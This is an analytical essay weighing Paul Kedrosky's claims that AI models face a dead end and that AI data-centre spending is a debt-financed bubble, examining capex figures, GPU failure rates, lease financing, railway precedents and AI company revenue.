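The interview came at an unlucky time, nine days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts that release as the first of three jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents over the following year. Those jumps were in software, where Kedrosky expected progress. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with his views. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, as Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Decades of human work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37. On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample,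 found by one of its models, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

Mathematics is like code in the way Kedrosky thought important. One false step ruins a proof, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line without a human judge. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of proofs and train it on the ones that pass. Kedrosky could therefore have predicted these results from his explanation if he had applied it to everything a computer can check, not just software. O'Bryant's experience also fits this wider version, since the model did well on the button, which it could test, but badly on maintainability, where it had no test to run.

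The wider version preserves his distinction but not his claim that the models' line of development is an architectural dead end. A checker can reject a bad proof, but it does not supply the idea for a good one, and the average Reddit user had no answer to either problem. The models that found these ideas came from that same line of development. People can also expand the set of checkable tasks by writing tests for work that had none.

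Evidence about pretraining bears more directly on his claim that the data was running out. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used OpenAI's records to calculate how fast pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text, has fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026) reports that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with his claim but does not fully refute it, because the unseen text was OpenAI's own code, and he expected models to keep improving on code. The figure also measures progress per year, not per dollar, so it doesn't show how much the improvement cost.

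The evidence is thinner for work that computers cannot check. In October 2026 Fowler quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", and added that he found free chatbots useful but unreliable. Kedrosky would expect this, but it may also be because most people have not used the best models or learned to use them well.

One of his remarks to Krugman also conflicts with his earlier work. He doubted that programming could keep increasing demand for AI, because it seemed "unrealistic" that everyone on earth would write software. In 2023 he had forecast that anyone would be able to. Both could be true, since people may be able to write programs and not bother, but the Anthropic figures suggest that he was wrong to focus on the number of programmers, because the amount of code can grow enormously while that number stays the same.

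Kedrosky reviewed his record in a November 2026 post. In the part that is free to read, he wrote that events had largely matched his general expectations. The one mistake he named was failing to foresee how closely the AI boom would become tied to government. He did not mention the cul-de-sac in that part.

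## The argument that AI data centres are a bubble

Kedrosky had been warning about the cost of AI since July 2025, months before he told Krugman that the models were near a dead end. He gave his clearest definition of the bubble to Derek Thompson, an American journalist, in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). In a bubble, he said, companies build so much infrastructure that the assets, however useful they prove later, cannot earn enough to repay the debt behind them. A crash follows, and somebody may then find another use for what remains.

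Kedrosky's claim is about the data centres' debts, and it would be wrong if those debts were repaid. He called AI "an incredibly important technology" and complained that people confuse his argument with the claim that AI is useless. His argument also doesn't depend on AI shares being overpriced. In the same interview he said that Microsoft's shares cost about as much, relative to expected profits, as those of the oil company Exxon. That price does not suggest a bubble, but a company with sensibly priced shares can still build too many data centres. Kedrosky does expect Nvidia's shares to fall sharply when building slows, though overpriced shares can crash without anyone defaulting on a loan.

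### The scale of the spending

In a July 2025 post, "Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy", Kedrosky reported that capital expenditure (capex) on AI might reach about 2 percent of American GDP that year. Others often credit him with the figure, but an extract posted by Willison (2025) shows that Kedrosky took it from another analyst. *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025* (2025), from the technology site Wccftech, explains the calculation. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and its sales to data centres were running at $156 billion a year. If Nvidia receives half of all AI capex, the total is $312 billion. Doubling this to include further spending, such as construction workers spending their wages, gives $624 billion, or 2.08 percent of a $30 trillion economy.

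The doubled figure estimates the effect of capex on the economy. Capex itself is 1.04 percent, and some of that was spent outside the US, since Nvidia sells worldwide. Advisor Perspectives (2025) got almost the same amount by adding up the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which was $313 billion a year in the second quarter. The match is partly coincidence, because that total includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out smaller builders.

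The multiplier affects how AI spending compares with earlier booms. According to Apollo, an investment firm, the telecoms buildout peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000. By that figure, Kedrosky was a little early when he said, before his August follow-up, *Honey, AI Capex Keeps Eating… Everything* (2025), that AI had overtaken telecoms.

His railway comparison caused more confusion. Kedrosky had written that AI capex, as a share of GDP, was about 20 percent of the railways' peak share, but Wccftech reported that American railway spending had peaked at about 20 percent of GDP. Tunguz (2025), a venture investor, puts that peak at 6 percent. A fifth of that is 1.2 percent of GDP, close to the estimate of AI capex without the multiplier.

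AI spending now looks large even without a multiplier. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that the same five companies' capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Forecasters expect more than $800 billion in 2026, around 2.5 percent of GDP. He estimates that the expected buildout would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year, and that this would exceed the railway boom. Tunguz's 6 percent is for the railway boom's peak, so Van Nieuwerburgh may be using a long-run average instead.

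### Half of economic growth

In September 2025 Kedrosky said in Thompson's *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst* (2025) that, by his calculation, data centres had supplied about half of American GDP growth in the first half of the year. He had tried four or five methods because he did not believe the answer. By March 2026 he put the share at 50 to 80 percent, depending on the quarter and the source. A small sector can supply a large share of growth if its spending rises quickly. For example, if GDP grows by 2 percent and capital spending on data centres rises from 1 to 2 percent of GDP, that spending has supplied about half of the growth.

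Renaissance Macro Research had made a similar estimate, quoted in Fortune (2025), that AI capital spending had added more to growth that year than all consumer spending. The estimate included information equipment and software, much of which has nothing to do with AI, and left out data centre buildings.

The main objection is that GDP measures what a country produces, not what it buys. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $65 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $65 million of imports, so GDP rises by only $35 million. Many of the chips and servers come from Asia, so a calculation based only on investment greatly overstates data centres' contribution to GDP. Kedrosky gave Thompson the full formula in March, including the subtraction of imports, but said everything except investment was roughly flat. This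 does not answer the objection, because imports might have fallen without the chips.

Estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth remain far apart. Fortune (2026) quoted an economist who put average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 at 2.5 percent and attributed 0.3 percentage points of that, or about an eighth, to AI-related sectors. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, also thought the effect was smaller than the talk suggested. But Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the country would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers".

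Kedrosky said much the same to Krugman. He also argued to him that AI was depriving other businesses of capital, so that a manufacturer outside the semiconductor industry could hardly raise money. If he is right, then without the AI boom some of the money would have gone into factories, and growth would have fallen by less than AI's measured contribution.

### How long the chips last

The telecoms boom left behind fibre-optic cable that later companies could use. Kedrosky expects AI to leave much less, because chips make up 60 to 70 percent of a data centre's cost and do not last. He compared a data centre full of GPUs to a warehouse full of bananas. Technology companies reply that the building, cooling and power connection will outlive the chips, and that owners can replace the chips. Kedrosky answered that an owner who got everything else for free would still have to pay most of the original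 cost again for new chips.

He told Krugman that the main problem was heat, not the arrival of better chips. Training a model runs the GPUs at full capacity day and night. Inference, running the finished model to answer requests, strains them less because demand falls at night. He likened the difference to that between two cars with 50 hours on the road, one from racing and the other from driving to church on Sundays. He put the GPUs' mean time between failures at about two and a half years, and said that a site with 10,000 or 20,000 of them should expect one to fail every three or four hours.

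These figures are inconsistent. With a mean time between failures of two and a half years, or about 21,900 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would lose one every 2.2 hours and a site with 20,000 would lose one every 1.1 hours. A loss every three or four hours implies a mean time between failures of 3.4 to 4.6 years at the smaller site and roughly seven to nine years at the larger one.

The slower rate resembles one that Meta published. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or one about every three hours. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220 of them, and the rest had other causes, such as software and network faults. That is about 11 years between failures for each chip, or around 9 percent of the chips failing each year. This is expensive, but far from the wholesale replacement Kedrosky described. However, engineers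 can restart some faulty chips, and 54 days of data cannot show how many will fail in their fourth year.

Rental prices provide newer evidence. In the full March interview, Thompson cited the investor Gavin Baker, who had noticed that rents for Nvidia's H100 chips, then about four years old, had risen over the previous two months. Some companies were still running six-year-old A100s at full capacity. This shows that old chips can keep earning money, but not how many have failed, because only the surviving chips are still in use.

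Kedrosky replied that chips used for inference naturally last longer, and that Nvidia was keeping prices up by limiting supply. He expected cheaper inference chips from companies such as Taalas, a Toronto startup, to undercut Nvidia. This argument relied much more on obsolescence than the one he had made in December. He could still be right, because a GPU that works perfectly loses value if a rival chip does the same work for much less. In March 2026, though, customers were paying more for old chips.

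How long AI chips last has a large effect on the accounts. Thompson (2025) wrote in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* that hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run the largest data centres, typically spread the cost of chips over five years, while most analysts expected them to replace their best chips after two or three. If all $800 billion of 2026 capex went into AI sites, and two-thirds of it was spent on equipment, that equipment would cost about $107 billion a year over five years, or about $213 billion a year over two and a half.

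### Who lends the money

Kedrosky's claim depends heavily on borrowing, because a company that overbuilds with its own cash loses only its own money. Instead of borrowing $10 billion itself for a data centre, a hyperscaler can help set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns only that project. Much of the money may come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market. The vehicle builds the data centre, leases it to the hyperscaler and uses the rent to repay the lenders. Because the vehicle is the borrower, the debt can stay off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

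Kedrosky worries that lenders judge a data centre's financing vehicle by its tenant. They know Google and Meta pay their bills, so they don't much care what happens inside the building. Investors like the resulting income, which makes it easy to finance the next data centre whether or not anyone needs it.

He also told Krugman about contracts that require a tenant who leaves early to pay the present value of the remaining rent. Some lenders had said they would welcome an early exit, because they could lend the money again sooner. Kedrosky called this a perverse incentive to make bad loans. But if the tenant repays the loan in full, it is not a bad loan for the lender, and the loss falls on the hyperscaler's shareholders.

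Lenders face more risk when the lease ends before the debt does. If the lease runs for four years and the loan for twelve, the tenant can demand a much lower rent in year five or move out, leaving the lenders with a building full of old chips. Kedrosky made this argument when Thompson objected that hyperscalers, unlike the railway startups, are among the richest companies in history. He said that the hyperscalers' wealth encourages people to lend too much and lets the companies bargain hard over renewals. How much this matters depends on the lengths of the leases and on any guarantees, which outsiders often cannot see. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly finds that these arrangements add debt, obscure what the hyperscalers may have to pay later, and leave investors exposed to whatever the assets are worth at the end.

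The hyperscalers' cash is also running short. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capex to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Partway through 2026, the bond investor PIMCO counted about $136 billion of new hyperscaler bonds, already more than in all of 2025. It also counted $822 billion of future lease obligations. Kedrosky was right to doubt that the companies could keep paying for everything themselves.

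Kedrosky calls the result a "rational bubble". A property developer signs a lease with an excellent tenant, a fund lends against the lease, and a technology company builds because it fears falling behind. Politicians support them all because they want to beat China. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, but together they produce too many data centres. Kedrosky is using the term to describe this failure of coordination. Economists normally use it more narrowly, for an asset that people knowingly buy for more than it is worth because they expect its price to keep rising.

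Kedrosky told Krugman that AI data centres were the first American bubble to combine property, loose credit, technology and government. The railways are a counterexample, since the transcontinental lines had federal land grants, government loans, a new technology and plenty of private debt.

Large investments can also be a reasonable bet. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter model companies that invest because a rare productivity boom may be coming. Their model matches planned spending only if the boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. Because they infer this number from the spending itself, it reflects what companies appear to expect, not whether they are right. If the boom doesn't come, they risk bankruptcy.

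### The railway precedent

Kedrosky's favourite precedent is the American railways. They were a good idea, but every builder hoped to be one of the few left at the end, so together they built too many lines. He says owners abandoned roughly half of the track laid in the peak periods, and a series of crashes ruined railways and banks. Yet by 1900 railways made up about 60 percent of the American stock market, roughly the share that technology companies have now. He hears the same ambition to be among the last ones left in AI executives who expect only two or three companies to survive.

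The railway precedent supports Kedrosky's distinction between a useful technology and a sound investment. The abandoned track is weaker evidence of overbuilding, because the network kept growing until 1916 and then lost much of its traffic to cars and lorries. A line that closed in 1950 may have repaid its builders long before.

Kedrosky also overstated his case when he said that an AI boom without a crash would be the first exception in modern economic history. Taxes paid for most of the interstate highways, and no comparable wave of defaults followed. Rural electrification, which is on his own list of bubbles, relied heavily on low-interest federal loans that borrowers mostly repaid. The historical pattern applies to booms funded by private debt, so the AI boom fits it better in 2026, when companies are borrowing heavily, than it did when they were mostly spending their own profits.

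### Can revenue catch up?

In October 2025 Thompson repeated an estimate by the writer Azeem Azhar that AI companies were spending about $400 billion a year on data centres and earning $60 billion. That was more than six dollars spent for each dollar earned, compared with about four for telecoms in the dot-com boom and two for railways in the 1870s.

Kedrosky did not expect sales to close the gap. He mocked forecasts that AI would capture a tenth of the world's $35 trillion wage bill, because if AI does the work cheaply, employers will no longer pay $35 trillion for it. He also dismissed the idea of five billion people paying $100 a month, or $6 trillion a year in total, because he thought they were more likely to use a small model that runs free on their phones. AI companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, and Kedrosky said that token prices had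 been dropping by 70 to 90 percent a year. At that rate, customers must use between three and ten times as many tokens each year to keep revenue level.

Six months after Kedrosky convinced him that AI was probably a bubble, Thompson changed his mind. In March 2026 he put the odds at 40 percent, down from about 80, because of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualised revenue every week. Thompson had also asked an agent to analyse a large government survey of how Americans spend their time. It produced ten graphs in five minutes, and an economist who spent several hours checking them got almost identical results.

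Kedrosky replied that programmers, who accounted for much of the growth, were "profoundly unrepresentative" of other workers. Code is easy to check, and every program needs tests and other supporting software, which take more tokens to write. Office workers more often want AI to shorten something, such as turning a long report into a few bullet points. He argued that even if every office worker adopted AI, token use would not grow as it had among programmers.

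Thompson found this compelling, but his own experiment counts against it. Although he is a journalist, his request became a data-analysis job whose answers an economist could check. Other office work may become more like programming once agents can write code to do it. Kedrosky's argument is stronger for tasks such as marketing, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

Revenue since March has been mixed. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, according to The Uncommon Founder and BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026*, and forecasters expected $50 billion by the end of June. In December 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed in two months. The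 Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. OpenAI's pause fits Kedrosky's prediction that the surge might not last, but it may also mean that customers went to Anthropic.

Together, these figures come to roughly $100 billion a year. The chips from 2026 alone would cost $107 billion a year even if they lasted five years, not counting electricity, staff or interest. This comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the hyperscalers also sell their own AI services and use the chips to improve products such as advertising. Even so, revenue has to keep growing quickly for the spending to pay off.

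### Lenders and local opposition

Kedrosky told Thompson that the bubble would burst first in credit. He expected Nvidia's orders to fall next, by half or more, because customers had ordered more chips than they needed to keep their place in the queue. Nvidia's suppliers and the makers of power equipment would then suffer. He saw an early sign in Blue Owl, a private credit firm that had briefly stopped investors from withdrawing money. But he also said such funds were in trouble partly because AI had hurt the software companies they had invested in, so Blue Owl's troubles were not clear evidence that data-centre loans were failing.

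Lenders' later nervousness is more relevant. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) reported in October that the price of insurance against default had soared since the summer for several AI companies. It was highest for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Oracle was also under strain. These prices show that lenders fear default, but they aren't evidence that any borrower has defaulted.

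Krugman predicted that the buildout in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection would not happen. He thought lenders would refuse to finance it, partly because cheap Chinese models would hold down profits, and that public opposition would stop many projects from getting permits. New York State had already introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres. Krugman hoped these obstacles would let the bubble deflate slowly, because projects that are never built leave no debt to default on. A slowdown would still hurt suppliers that had expanded to meet the orders, and it would not help lenders that had financed data centres already built.
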